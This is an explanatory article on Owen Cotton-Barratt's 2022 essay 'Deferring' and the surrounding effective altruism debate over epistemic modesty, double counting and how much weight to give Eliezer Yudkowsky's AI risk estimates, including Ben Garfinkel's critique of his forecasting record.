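# Owen Cotton-Barratt's "Deferring" and the 2022 dispute over deference on AI risk in effective altruism

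## Background: deference and AI risk before May 2022

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its early work centred on global poverty. By the late 2010s many members believed that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects, and some had changed careers as a result. In May 2022 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician long active in the movement, published "Deferring", an essay on when it is healthy to adopt someone else's view in place of your own. AI risk appears in the essay only as an example, but his readers were already arguing over whether they had taken their beliefs about AI too readily from a few prominent people. The most prominent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger for some twenty years and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research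 Institute (MIRI), which works on it.

Some reliance on others was unavoidable. Whether a very capable machine would escape its makers' control was a technical question about systems that did not yet exist, so people had to argue from thought experiments, the history of other technologies and the behaviour of much weaker programs. In his London conference talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that probably fewer than a hundred people in the world, depending on how one counted, were working on AI safety or governance with the very long run in mind. The published case for an AI catastrophe consisted mostly of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky's essays. Hardly any sceptical expert had answered it point by point, and doubters without expertise might keep quiet for fear of sounding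 ignorant. Events could not correct a mistake in time either, because the long-run future had not happened yet. A newcomer could read the same few texts as everyone else, and then had to decide how far to trust the people who wrote them.

### Two numbers for one question

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A forecaster is well calibrated if their credences match how often the predicted events happen, so that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely occur. Nobody can check a credence in human extinction this way, because extinction can happen at most once and would leave no one to record the result. To judge whether someone who forecasts AI catastrophe is well calibrated, people have to look at that person's predictions about other things.

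Suppose a woman reads the main arguments and concludes that there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. This is her independent impression, meaning what she would believe if she considered only the arguments and evidence she has assessed herself. She then learns that people who have studied the subject for years put the chance at about 20%, but she hears no new arguments. If she gives their estimate two-thirds of the weight and her own one-third, she arrives at 15%. This is her all-things-considered view, which also takes other people's opinions into account.

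The EA Forum's *Epistemic deference*, a reference entry on the movement's main discussion site, applies the term to any updating on what others appear to believe, even by someone who finds their reasons unpersuasive. The woman in the example does something more specific. She engages in epistemic deferring: she gives other people's view more weight than her own because she thinks they are better placed to know. (Cotton-Barratt would later separate this from going along with an employer because one has agreed to.)

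Deferring is easy to confuse with epistemic modesty, the position that your own view deserves no special weight against those of equally well-placed people. *Epistemic deference*, a short note with the same title as the Forum entry, distinguishes the two. A modest person tries to average the opinions around them, perhaps weighted by expertise, while a deferential person can adopt one individual's beliefs, which is highly immodest when experts disagree.

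### How much weight should your own view get?

The fullest defence of modesty within the movement is Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (October 2017). Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, argued that in almost all cases a person's credence should follow the balance of opinion among their epistemic peers (people equally well placed to judge) and superiors. He held that a person should count their own conviction as only one peer's opinion.

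His main argument is from symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they know about a particular tree. Adam still gives a credence of 0.8 to its being an oak, and Beatrice 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are peers. He should say 0.6, since he has no reason to favour either of them and doing so would raise his expected error. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about the disagreement, so if 0.6 is Oliver's best estimate, it is hard to see why Adam should hold a different one. Having seen the leaves does not give Adam a reason to depart from 0.6. His 0.8 already reflects what he made of the leaves, so moving the average back towards 0.8 would count them twice.

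Averaging helps more as the number of guessers grows. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is that of a single guess divided by the square root of the number of guessers, so averaging ten guesses cuts the error by a factor of about three, and averaging a hundred cuts it by a factor of ten. Lewis thought people should move even further towards the views of others who know more. He compared a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, because the sundial adds almost nothing once you can read the clock. On his account, the woman in the example probably stopped too early at 15% and should go most of the way to 20%.

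Yudkowsky was publishing the opposite case in the same weeks, in chapters of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In one example, he argued that an amateur could be confident that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was badly wrong. He thought it was a mistake to respond as a modest reasoner would, by looking for reasons why the bank might be right, such as Japan's ageing population or its government debt. Share prices are hard to beat because a trader who spots a mispriced share can profit by correcting the price. Nobody outside the Bank of Japan could make money by correcting its policy, so a mistake could persist even if outsiders could see it. On this view, how far to trust experts should be judged field by field, from the incentives they work under, and a general rule of humility ignores that information.

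Defenders of modesty often appeal to Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two ideal reasoners with the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. If two real people still disagree after a full exchange, at least one of them has made a mistake. But the theorem doesn't show which one, and it doesn't imply that they should average their estimates. Lewis himself relayed a problem case from the programmer Hal Finney. Two people want to know whether two hidden coins both landed heads, and each has learned the result of a different coin. Both report a probability of 1/2. Each can now infer that the other's coin was heads, because otherwise the other would have said zero, so both should become certain that both coins landed heads. Averaging would have left them at 1/2. Lewis conceded that simple averaging fails in such cases and offered it as an approximation to some better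 rule.

Lewis conceded less on the practical question. He asked anyone who had found a reason to discount the experts, "How are you better?" Ideological bias among economists is a reason to trust them less, but amateurs have ideologies too, and know less economics. Lewis thought people with a reputation for being right against the consensus were like venture capitalists, in that their bold guesses succeeded more often than chance would predict but still usually failed. A good contrarian's dissent should therefore make people less confident in the consensus without persuading them that the contrarian is right. This seems the stronger position as a default. Yudkowsky's examples show that outsiders are sometimes right and can sometimes explain why in advance, but not that people who feel entitled to overrule experts are usually right. Many of Yudkowsky's readers held milder views on deference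 than Lewis did. When Lewis posted his essay on the discussion site LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one commenter worried that people would think Yudkowsky was attacking only the strong version.

People could also put off choosing between the two by stating their "impressions" and "beliefs" separately. Finney had started a discussion in 2008 about what to call the different kinds of belief, and by 2017 many people in these circles were reporting both. Michael Aird's post "Independent impressions" gave the practice its usual name in the movement in September 2021. Lewis recommended it himself, although it is sometimes contrasted with modesty, and his arithmetic is the best argument for it. Suppose Adam's figure is 0.8, and Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 out of respect for him and then reports only the 0.6. Charlie, whose own impression is 0.4, averages the three figures and gets 0.6.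 If Beatrice had reported her impression, he would have got about 0.53. Charlie's average counts Adam's opinion one and a half times, though nobody has done anything that looks unreasonable. Separate reporting also keeps inquiry going. If everyone adopted the consensus and stopped there, no one would discover that it was wrong, but a researcher who keeps the two numbers apart can work on an unpopular idea while admitting that it will probably fail.

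The habit has a weakness that matters a good deal for AI risk. Impressions formed without consulting anyone's conclusions are still not independent if everyone has read the same two authors. The square-root rule then no longer holds. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred guesses is only about 1.4 times as accurate as a single guess.

Modesty is also hard to apply to AI risk, because it requires a class of experts to defer to. Lewis saw the general problem. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, though most philosophers do not, and Lewis discounted the specialists' view somewhat because believers are more likely to take up the subject. Both problems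 applied to AI risk. Garfinkel had told his London audience that many AI researchers, perhaps most, found the worry implausible when they met a summary of it. The people who had studied it longest were far more alarmed, but they had often begun studying it because they were alarmed. A person could therefore follow Lewis's advice exactly and reach an estimate close to either group's.

### Complaints of too much deference

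Lewis accused the movement's members of arrogance towards outside experts and of "fawning obeisance to a small set of people" within their own ranks. He thought this led the community to settle on one eccentric and overconfident view, when it might at least have had many such views.

Garfinkel made a related complaint about AI specifically. On 9 July 2020 Howie Lempel, Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published an interview with him, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He explained why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still thought AI safety was a high priority. Four days later he opened a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where a reader asked whether the movement had shown too little modesty about AI risk, or so much that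 "everyone just deferred to everyone else".

Garfinkel answered that something had gone wrong, though he was not sure what. He remembered a time a few years earlier when people around him expected human-level AI to arrive soon and suddenly, and wondered whether there was any point in starting a doctorate in machine learning. Those views had since softened, but new evidence could not fully explain the change, because many of the arguments behind it could have been made a decade earlier, and some had been. He thought that people should have done more to criticise the classic arguments in the years just after Bostrom's book, and that there had been "too much epistemic deference within the community". He also thought that people had often underestimated how uncertain, and how hopeful, its prominent members were, so some may have deferred to opinions those members did not hold.

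This was one man's recollection, as he said himself, and not everyone in the thread remembered it the same way. One colleague recalled no general shift in opinion and no serious talk of doctorates being too slow, while the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Garfinkel's account closer to his own experience. The first colleague did agree about deference. Around 2016 and 2017, he had seen people study short, cryptic remarks that came third-hand from someone they presumed to be an authority. For a while, those around him were excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", although they didn't know who these people were or how short the timelines were. He thought most of them, himself included, would have done better to take an online course in machine learning.

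### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had adopted a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that neither MIRI nor anyone else had a workable way to make a machine more intelligent than humans pursue what its makers intend, and that humanity was not going to find one or even try very hard. He gave no exact probability of survival, but wrote of projects that would double humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%", both figures being so small that they round to zero.

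The proposal was less fatalistic than its title. Yudkowsky defined dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Every doubling of the odds counts the same on this scale, so a project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much dignity as one that raises it from 50% to 67%. People could therefore keep doing useful work without believing that it would succeed. He warned them against pretending that the situation was better than it was, and against desperate or unethical schemes, which he expected to fail and do harm. The post was dated April 1, which left room for doubt about how seriously he meant it. An imaginary questioner in the post asks whether it is an April Fool's joke, and the answer is yes, though few readers can have believed that.

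Yudkowsky also addressed the dispute over modesty in the post. When the questioner asks simply to be told which picture of the world is true, Yudkowsky replies that many effective altruists think it wrong to believe one person without also giving weight to other people's opinions, and that plenty of serious people will say there are decades left. The questioner then asks about assigning some small probability to Yudkowsky being right. Yudkowsky answers that he would rather they didn't if their only reason is a sense of obligation.

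Readers left more than five hundred comments. One wrote that the post had finally persuaded them to work on the problem, and another that it had brought them to tears. Much of the argument was about morale. A reply titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, and objected that "dying with dignity" was a depressing way to think about improving the odds. It did not dispute the estimate, which Yudkowsky had asserted more than argued for in his post. Readers who could not assess the technical claims had little basis for judging them except who was making them.

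On that question, one commenter said that Yudkowsky's opinion deserved far more attention than a stranger's because he had worked on the problem for years. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, thought highly of his judgement but replied that he was "still some guy who can be wrong about things", and that founders and authorities get things wrong more easily in a young, unsettled field than in a normal science. Bensinger added that most people working full-time on the problem put the chance of catastrophe far lower than Yudkowsky did.

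## May and early June 2022: Cotton-Barratt's essay and the replies to it

In *Deferring* (2022), Cotton-Barratt tried to state a position between the arguments he sometimes heard for and against deferring. He posted the essay on the EA Forum on 12 May, six weeks after "Death with Dignity". Gregory Lewis was among those who commented on a draft. Cotton-Barratt does not name Yudkowsky in the essay, and he mentions AI risk once, when an imagined speaker hears that many clever people take it seriously, thinks it sounds mad, and decides to look into it more.

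### Two reasons to go along with someone

Cotton-Barratt separates two reasons for deferring. In epistemic deferring, a person relies on someone who probably knows better, as when a visitor asks a local where to get good coffee. Deferring to authority, which he defines as adopting a view "because of a social contract to do so", includes cutting carrots a friend's way when helping them cook dinner, despite thinking another way is better. His other examples of deferring to authority include obeying a boss, a client or the law.

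Someone can make the same decision for either reason. An employee might follow her manager's plan because he has seen more projects than she has, or because she agreed to follow his plans when she took the job. If she trusts his experience, she should become more confident that the plan is good, but if she is only keeping to the agreement, her opinion of the plan should not change.

Cotton-Barratt argues for epistemic deferring on the grounds that, for most questions, you can find a person or institution whose judgement would be better than yours if they knew the facts you know. Deferring is therefore correct to the extent that you want an accurate answer above all else and are willing to make the effort to find that better judgement. When these conditions hold only in part, he recommends deferring in part. For example, someone whose friends and family overwhelmingly favour one job might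 take it if they slightly preferred another, but not if they clearly preferred the other.

A student who hopes to do research on AI risk doesn't fully meet either condition. She wants to understand the subject as well as be right about it, and finding the best judge takes a lot of work when the candidates disagree about almost everything.

### Four ways it goes wrong

The obvious failure is to defer to the wrong person, either by mistaking someone for an expert or by staying in a social contract it would be better to leave.

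Deferring can also fail when the other person is wiser. Suppose Aditi would make a better decision than Sarah. If Sarah cannot explain enough of her situation to Aditi, or the right decision involves more detail than Aditi can pass back, Sarah may do worse by deferring than by deciding alone. Cotton-Barratt calls this insufficient bandwidth. When a reader asked what he meant, he contrasted acting on a plan from an article with questioning its author for three hours. In the extreme case, Sarah guesses what Aditi would say from something Aditi once wrote. The people who had pored over cryptic third-hand remarks about AI a few years earlier had hardly more information than that. Cotton-Barratt thought low bandwidth harmed decisions more than it harmed beliefs about facts, because a good decision usually depends on a lot of local detail.

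Deferring can also slow learning, because people who act on their own ideas find out sooner where those ideas are wrong. Some deferring still helps a learner, especially at the start or when someone points out a consideration that the learner had dismissed and so never examined.

The last failure is confusion about what one believes and why. Someone who forgets that a belief was borrowed may go on deferring long after learning enough to judge the question alone. People can also come to believe a working assumption, as when an employee acts as if the company's strategy is right because the job requires it, and a year later thinks it is right. Leaders sometimes encourage this by treating private doubt as a threat to the team. Senior people also see a junior colleague's independent agreement as a sign of good judgement, which gives junior colleagues a reason to present borrowed opinions as their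 own. Cotton-Barratt thought all of these problems were harder to correct when people did not know that anyone was deferring.

### Chains and double counting

A deference chain is a sequence of people who each take a view from the person before them. When the chain is long, very little information can pass between the people at the far end and whoever first had the idea. Updates also travel slowly, so others may keep repeating the old view for some time after the originators change their minds. And when belonging to a group depends on holding a view, people have a reason to hold it that is unrelated to whether it is true.

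Confidence can also grow as a claim is passed on. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Deferring* pointed to his earlier post, *Uninformed Elevation of Trust*, about the habit of trusting a claim as much as its source, however unsure the source is. Suppose a researcher says some development in AI is 60% likely, and a listener thinks the researcher is right nine times out of ten. The listener may come away 90% sure of the development, although even complete trust in the researcher would justify only 60%.

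Cotton-Barratt thought people needed chains of deference, because nobody can learn enough about every field to know whom to trust in it. He preferred a group to defer openly to a single source, such as an expert report or a prediction market, so that everyone could see what was happening. He also wanted some people to shorten the chain by investigating a question themselves. He modeled this on a practice that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described in *Minimal-trust investigations* as the most formative for his own thinking. Karnofsky admitted that he still took some things on trust, such as brushing his teeth twice a day without having read a study of whether it works.

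The essay only briefly mentions the double counting that Lewis had warned about, but a commenter, calebp, gave an example in which Jemima announces that people whose names start with J are generally very clever. Mark is doubtful, but he agrees because she has more experience of having such a name. Mary joins them and gives way because the other two disagree with her. Bill then finds three people who believe the claim, but this gives him only one piece of evidence, Jemima's experience, because Mark and Mary are repeating what she said.

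This error can be large. To use invented numbers, suppose Bill starts with odds of 1 to 10 that the claim is true, or about 9%, and Jemima was three times as likely to have had her experience if the claim is true as if it is false. Bill should multiply his odds by three, which gives 3 to 10, or about 23%. If he treats Mark and Mary as independent witnesses with evidence as good as hers, he multiplies by three twice more and gets 27 to 10, or about 73%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the claim since Jemima spoke.

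The right multiplier for Mark depends on how much more likely he was to agree with Jemima if she was right than if she was wrong. If he would have agreed either way, the multiplier is one, and his agreement adds nothing. Philosophers have argued over whether this is true of all copied opinions. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three equally able classmates. Anna has one answer and Beth and Chad have the other, but Chad copied his from Beth. The student seems to have no reason to go with the majority. Barnett defends that verdict against Jennifer Lackey, who objects that Chad may have checked whether Beth was reliable before copying her, in which case his copying is evidence that she is. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, also denies that dependent opinions are always worthless.

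Lackey's point is sound, but it usually makes only a modest difference. If Mark would endorse a true claim of Jemima's 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, his agreement multiplies the odds that her claim is true by 1.5, and Bill should move from 23% to about 31%. On AI risk, someone who has spent a month trying to refute Yudkowsky and failed gives stronger evidence by agreeing with him than someone who heard the conclusion from a friend. A listener can't tell the two apart unless they say how they came to their view.

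Cotton-Barratt agreed that double counting was worrying, but he was more worried about deferring that interferes with how people form beliefs and about confusion between the two reasons for deferring.

### When to defer, and to which experts

Cotton-Barratt recommends epistemic deferring early in learning any "paradigm", his term for a body of knowledge with something like agreed measures of progress. His examples are a new subfield of chemistry and riding a unicycle. The learner should assume that the teacher is right while staying intensely curious about why. He says he is not giving this advice for fields without such measures, such as cause prioritisation, which compares the world's problems to decide which to work on. He is more confused about what to recommend there, though he thinks it helps to hear existing ideas.

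This exception is large because many beginners among his readers faced the choice of whether to give up work on malaria for work on AI, which is a question of cause prioritisation. The essay's clearest advice to beginners therefore does not cover that choice.

The essay's other recommendation could still apply to them. It covers cases where a good answer is worth the effort of finding out whom to trust and at least one other condition holds, for example that you don't hope to master the topic, that the results of your choice might teach you little, or that you intend to defer only slightly. A very important question can also justify a thorough search for the right adviser. A donor with no wish to study AI could defer on these grounds, while a future researcher would have less reason to. Cotton-Barratt adds that people can ask for advice and learn from it without deferring to the adviser.

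Even a thorough search can go wrong if the experts entered their field because of what they already believed, as Lewis had suspected of philosophers of religion. A commenter called Emrik raised this in the thread and thought it most likely true of experts on threats to human survival. Emrik's post *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* adds that a field's members will be unusually convinced of its premises even if they are all perfectly rational, because people come across different evidence, and those whose evidence makes the field look important are more likely to join it.

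Suppose a thousand sensible people look into a possible danger, and each finds a clue that is right 60% of the time. If the danger is imaginary, 400 of them will still find a clue that it is real. If those 400 take up the subject and the other 600 go back to their old jobs, a survey of specialists will show unanimous alarm. If the danger were real, the survey would show the same unanimity among 600 specialists. To learn anything from the survey, one would need to know how many people had looked into the danger and left.

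One reader of that post objected that rational experts would pool their evidence and agree, as in Aumann's theorem. Emrik replied that, for this to happen, the experts would have to share every belief faster than any of them formed new ones. Another reader rejected the post's examples, arguing for instance that string theory is meaningful mathematics whether or not it describes our world. That is a fair complaint about string theory, but it doesn't address the post's mechanism.

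As a remedy, Emrik proposed that people take on different roles. Experts should make themselves safe to defer to by reporting what the arguments and evidence suggest to them, and should be very reluctant to move their opinions towards those of other experts. Explorers should try neglected ideas, even if this makes their own opinions less accurate on average. Decision-makers should use all the information they can get, including other people's opinions, because so much depends on their being right. In a later comment, Emrik added that decision-makers may be unsafe to defer to because they have adopted so many of their views from others.

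This would prevent much double counting, but only if readers know which role a writer is playing. Emrik claimed to be an explorer and "Not safe to defer to", but few people who publish opinions on AI risk label themselves this way. Emrik was nonetheless optimistic about the movement, partly because people mostly deferred to those of higher status, so leaders seldom heard their own opinions repeated to them as if they were new evidence. That protects leaders from double counting, but it doesn't protect Bill. Cotton-Barratt thought the movement compared well with most communities but was still some way from the ideal.

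### Deferring to authority at work

The most contested part of the essay is about jobs. Effective altruists admire people who think for themselves and act on their own conscience, and Cotton-Barratt thought this made them reluctant to ask anyone to defer to their authority. He called this reluctance a mistake. A large software project needs someone to settle the main design choices because its members will never all agree on them. He argued that leaders who won't ask people to follow a plan they disagree with will use social pressure to make everyone agree with it. He expected this to coordinate people less well and do more damage to their beliefs.

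He therefore wanted more people to be happy in jobs where they help with an agenda without being fully convinced of it. For example, an engineer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% could work for an organisation whose founders put it at 50%, and follow their plans while still giving 5% as her own estimate. She could tell her boss when another plan looked better and watch for a job that suited her own views. Cotton-Barratt did not want every job to be like this, and he also valued positions that left people free to follow their own judgement. But he feared that if too few people were willing to take jobs like the engineer's, nobody could attempt a project that needed more than six people to work together.

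The argument depends on pressure to conform replacing orders when leaders avoid giving them, but Cotton-Barratt gave no examples of this. Vaidehi Agarwalla, a commenter who agreed with much of the essay, asked who these unconvinced employees would be. She did not object to junior operations staff doubting an AI organisation's research agenda, but was uneasy about unconvinced people whose job was to build the movement. Cotton-Barratt was content for senior technical staff to disagree with the agenda to some extent. He shared some of her unease about movement-building, chiefly where people deferred with little bandwidth or without realising it.

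A commenter called HowieL objected to the word "authority", which he said suggested obeying people because they have power over you. He also thought the definition was wrong, because in most of the examples people act on someone else's view without adopting it. Cotton-Barratt suggested "delegating choices" instead, which also suited a case he had in mind, where a boss lets a subordinate make a decision and then goes along with it despite disagreeing. HowieL liked the suggestion, and Agarwalla urged Cotton-Barratt to add it to the post. HowieL's criticism of the definition seems right. If deferring to authority means adopting a view, an employee who follows orders has already let a working assumption become a belief, which Cotton-Barratt wanted to prevent.

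The post drew enough downvotes in its first day that Cotton-Barratt asked readers what was wrong with it. Michael Plant, who worked on measuring wellbeing, answered that he had found it "tone-deaf, indeed chilling". A lot of money was arriving in the movement, and its central organisations seemed to him to be pushing longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. He took the post as further advice to defer to authority, and wrote that the combination had the flavour of "join our elite society, see the truth, obey your leaders".

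Cotton-Barratt replied that he was trying to prevent exactly this dynamic, and that he thought much of the damage came from confusing the two kinds of deferring. By authority he had meant authority over a particular matter, such as a project. He wanted more of some kinds of deferring and less of others, and overall leaned towards "a bit less", though not confidently enough to make it a headline. One reader had not got Plant's impression from the post, and calebp considered Plant's summary a bit of a straw man. The summary was inaccurate, since Cotton-Barratt's essay asks employees to keep their own opinions and to say when they disagree. But a reader already worried about the movement's leaders could easily have taken the phrase "deferring to authority" the way Plant did.

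Plant found the reply reassuring. He said he had hoped the post would be about a response he often got when he described his research. People told him it seemed plausible and they could think of no objection, but they were going to defer to GiveWell anyway.

### Savoie's complaint and Schubert's answer

On 7 June, Joey Savoie (2022) made much the same complaint in *Deference Culture in EA*. Savoie, a co-founder of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, said he often talked to highly involved effective altruists who were still deferring on which cause to support or which career to choose, without having investigated for themselves. He thought it was bad advice to tell everyone to defer more, or everyone to defer less, because people should defer less as they learn more.

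Savoie compared two donors. John has read one book about effective altruism and gives 10% to charities that GiveWell recommends, which Savoie considered ideal for someone with little time to spend on it. Sally has led a university group, works for an effective altruist organisation, and knows of promising projects that few people in the movement have heard of. She spends several dozen hours investigating a few of them, then decides that professional grantmakers must know better and splits her donation evenly between their funds. Savoie saw this as a loss, because with a different job Sally could have been one of the grantmakers. He also thought people should defer less on questions of value. GiveWell can tell a donor that fighting malaria is a reliable way to save lives, but it is much less sure how to weigh saving a life against raising incomes.

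A commenter called kokotajlod asked which other groups Savoie had in mind. Kokotajlod suggested that graduate students and law students might defer just as often but not mention it, whereas effective altruists say they are deferring because others expect them to justify their beliefs. Another reader replied that the fair comparison was with the movement's own standards. Kokotajlod accepted this and described being frustrated by how much people deferred on when advanced AI would arrive. A third commenter argued that the movement should contain more disagreement than it did. This commenter found it surprising that so many members had become longtermists, since many of the movement's conclusions rest on moral philosophy and long-range prediction, where experts may have little advantage over a bright student. The commenter thought deference could explain this, but so could a tendency for people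 who already leaned towards longtermism to join.

Stefan Schubert, a researcher who studied the psychology of effective altruism, thought that many effective altruists deferred too little. He argued that people deciding what to do should, as a first approximation, give their own beliefs no more weight than other people's, and that most people give their own far too much. He thought effective altruists had moved away from this habit but doubted that they had moved far enough, except perhaps for some professionals at the largest organisations. If most people defer too little, that is a reason to expect the same of any group, but it doesn't show how far effective altruists had moved from the habit.

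Emrik objected to the equal weighting with a calculation. Two people start with odds of 1 to 6 on some claim, or about 14%. One sees evidence that takes her to 2 to 1, or 67%. The other, equally rational, sees entirely separate evidence and reaches 1 to 2, or 33%. Under equal weighting, both would settle on 50%. But his evidence tripled his odds, so she should triple hers to 6 to 1, or 86%, becoming more confident even though his estimate is lower than hers. For this reason, an older post, *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, recommends that people tell each other how strongly their evidence points, as well as their final estimates. The calculation requires knowing the other person's starting odds and that the evidence is separate, and people at the end of a deference chain seldom know either.

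Savoie replied to Schubert that experience is a poor guide when research institutes hire people who already share their outlook, and that people often assume causes have been compared more carefully than they have. He added that established figures had advised against founding both Charity Entrepreneurship and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that was then funding much of the movement's expansion. FTX collapsed in fraud five months later, so only the Charity Entrepreneurship example still supports his argument.

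When Agarwalla asked for specific cases of too little deference, Schubert said he could not prove any. He pointed to people pursuing projects he considered much less effective than the best ones, and to Forum critics who attacked longstanding practices without considering that people who had thought about them for longer might have seen something the critics had missed. He acknowledged that readers who did not share his fairly conventional longtermism might disagree about who should have deferred.

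## June 2022: Garfinkel's case against giving Yudkowsky extra weight

On 19 June, twelve days after Savoie complained about deference in general, Garfinkel (2022) published *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*. He argued that people estimating the danger from AI should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

Garfinkel recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he noted that Yudkowsky had often warned against excessive deference himself. He was concerned about readers who raised their own estimates of the risk because Yudkowsky, in particular, thought humanity was doomed. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, in the low to middle single digits, in per cent. He said that this estimate fluctuated a lot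 and that it was still extremely high.

Garfinkel thought too much pessimism would do practical harm. People might neglect other risks, including other risks from AI, and newcomers might become anxious and alienated. Outsiders might see the movement as irrational, cultish or even threatening, which would make it harder to recruit and keep people. He later added that there was a small chance someone convinced of imminent doom would do something drastic and harmful.

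### The six examples

Garfinkel supported his thesis with six examples from Yudkowsky's career. Garfinkel called them "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because many people already respected Yudkowsky highly and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successful predictions. Garfinkel also gave himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something in the post.

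The earliest example is an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty. In it, he predicted that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". Garfinkel read the essay as predicting human extinction by default. The institute that became MIRI originally set out to build a superintelligent AI, partly to do so before nanotechnology arrived. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team also announced Flare, a new programming language for building the AI, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

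The third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about takeoff, the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who find some deep insights and write an AI that can improve its own code. It would need little computing power and would soon transform the world. Hanson suggested that this meant economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky replied that, after some years of slower progress, such growth might come at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought that a claim of even ten orders of magnitude would need very strong arguments, and he found Yudkowsky's weak. One was that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel accepted that ten million lines of code might therefore be enough to match a human mind, but pointed out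 that a lack of computing power could still hold progress back.

Two more examples concern arguments that Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had trusted too much. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, although the case for it relied on a sudden takeoff and had other important gaps. He also made "coherence arguments" central to a 2016 introductory talk. These start from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some quantity called utility. The argument for danger is that a very intelligent machine would be consistent, would therefore maximise something, and would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Rohin Shah had objected that the theorem does not show this, because any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility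 function.

Garfinkel's last example was that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of this mixed record. Yudkowsky had written essays disowning his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel read them as explaining why Yudkowsky had been slow to worry about misaligned AI, without examining why his forecasts had failed.

By 2022 only the first two predictions had clearly failed. Garfinkel thought the third was very likely to fail, since huge amounts of data and computing power had driven recent progress, but it remained untested because nobody had yet built the kind of AI it described. Whether the fourth and fifth count against Yudkowsky depends on whether the reader accepts Garfinkel's criticism of the arguments, and Garfinkel told readers to disregard the fourth if they found it unfair. This is a serious limitation, because the post was meant for people who could not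 easily assess the arguments. A reader deciding whether to trust Yudkowsky on takeoff would have to defer to Garfinkel before counting Yudkowsky's views on takeoff against him.

### Were the early failures relevant?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went through the list in a long comment. He compared the nanotechnology essay to something written at school, when he himself had believed that nuclear power stations were quite likely to explode in any given year. On his website, Yudkowsky told visitors to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Habryka also noted that Yudkowsky had called the 2001 date "only a guess".

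Garfinkel answered that few twenty-year-olds conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and devote years to preventing it. He added that the old prediction closely resembled the new one. Rob Bensinger agreed that such behaviour was unusual but drew the opposite conclusion about Yudkowsky's character, because he thought worse of people who hold alarming beliefs and do nothing about them. He also noted that Yudkowsky had written most of the essay at seventeen, and that its "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" might have meant only that nanotechnology would be misused, not that it would cause extinction. He accepted the dates as evidence that Yudkowsky expected technologies too soon.

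Another commenter doubted that survival should count against someone who predicted extinction, since nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Someone replied with an example of two captives, one of whom is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. If he is right, the chance of surviving ten minutes is 1 in 1,024. Surviving that long should therefore cut the odds that he is right from 99 to 1 to about 1 to 10, and after twelve hours nobody should believe him. The first commenter conceded the point but was still uneasy that someone who predicts extinction can lose credibility for being wrong but never gain any for being right. This problem matters less for Yudkowsky's essay, which also made a prediction people could check, that nanotechnology would exist by 2010.

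Yudkowsky's disavowal does not remove the mistakes from his record, as one reader said, but learning from them would make him less likely to repeat them. Habryka cited a dialogue in which Yudkowsky admits error, mocking "a certain teenaged futurist" for his 1999 forecasts. Garfinkel wanted Yudkowsky to go further and explain what he had learned from the failures and how he had applied it to his forecasts about AI.

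### The disputed examples

Habryka thought Yudkowsky's later views were mostly correct. His own estimate of the chance of doom was above 50%, so he considered Yudkowsky's earlier estimate of 50% too low, if anything. Habryka also thought the sixth example was contradictory, because Yudkowsky still believed the disputed arguments and so could not be expected to admit he had been wrong about them.

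Habryka said the basic argument for AI risk was much the same whether takeoff, AI's rise from human level to far beyond it, took a week or four years. Garfinkel replied by citing a 2016 exchange in which Yudkowsky had listed rapid capability gains among the premises of his argument. He added that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses a fast takeoff at length before turning to what an AI would want. Habryka then agreed that the classic arguments assumed a takeoff of somewhere between a week and ten years, which left the two disagreeing mainly about what counts as fast.

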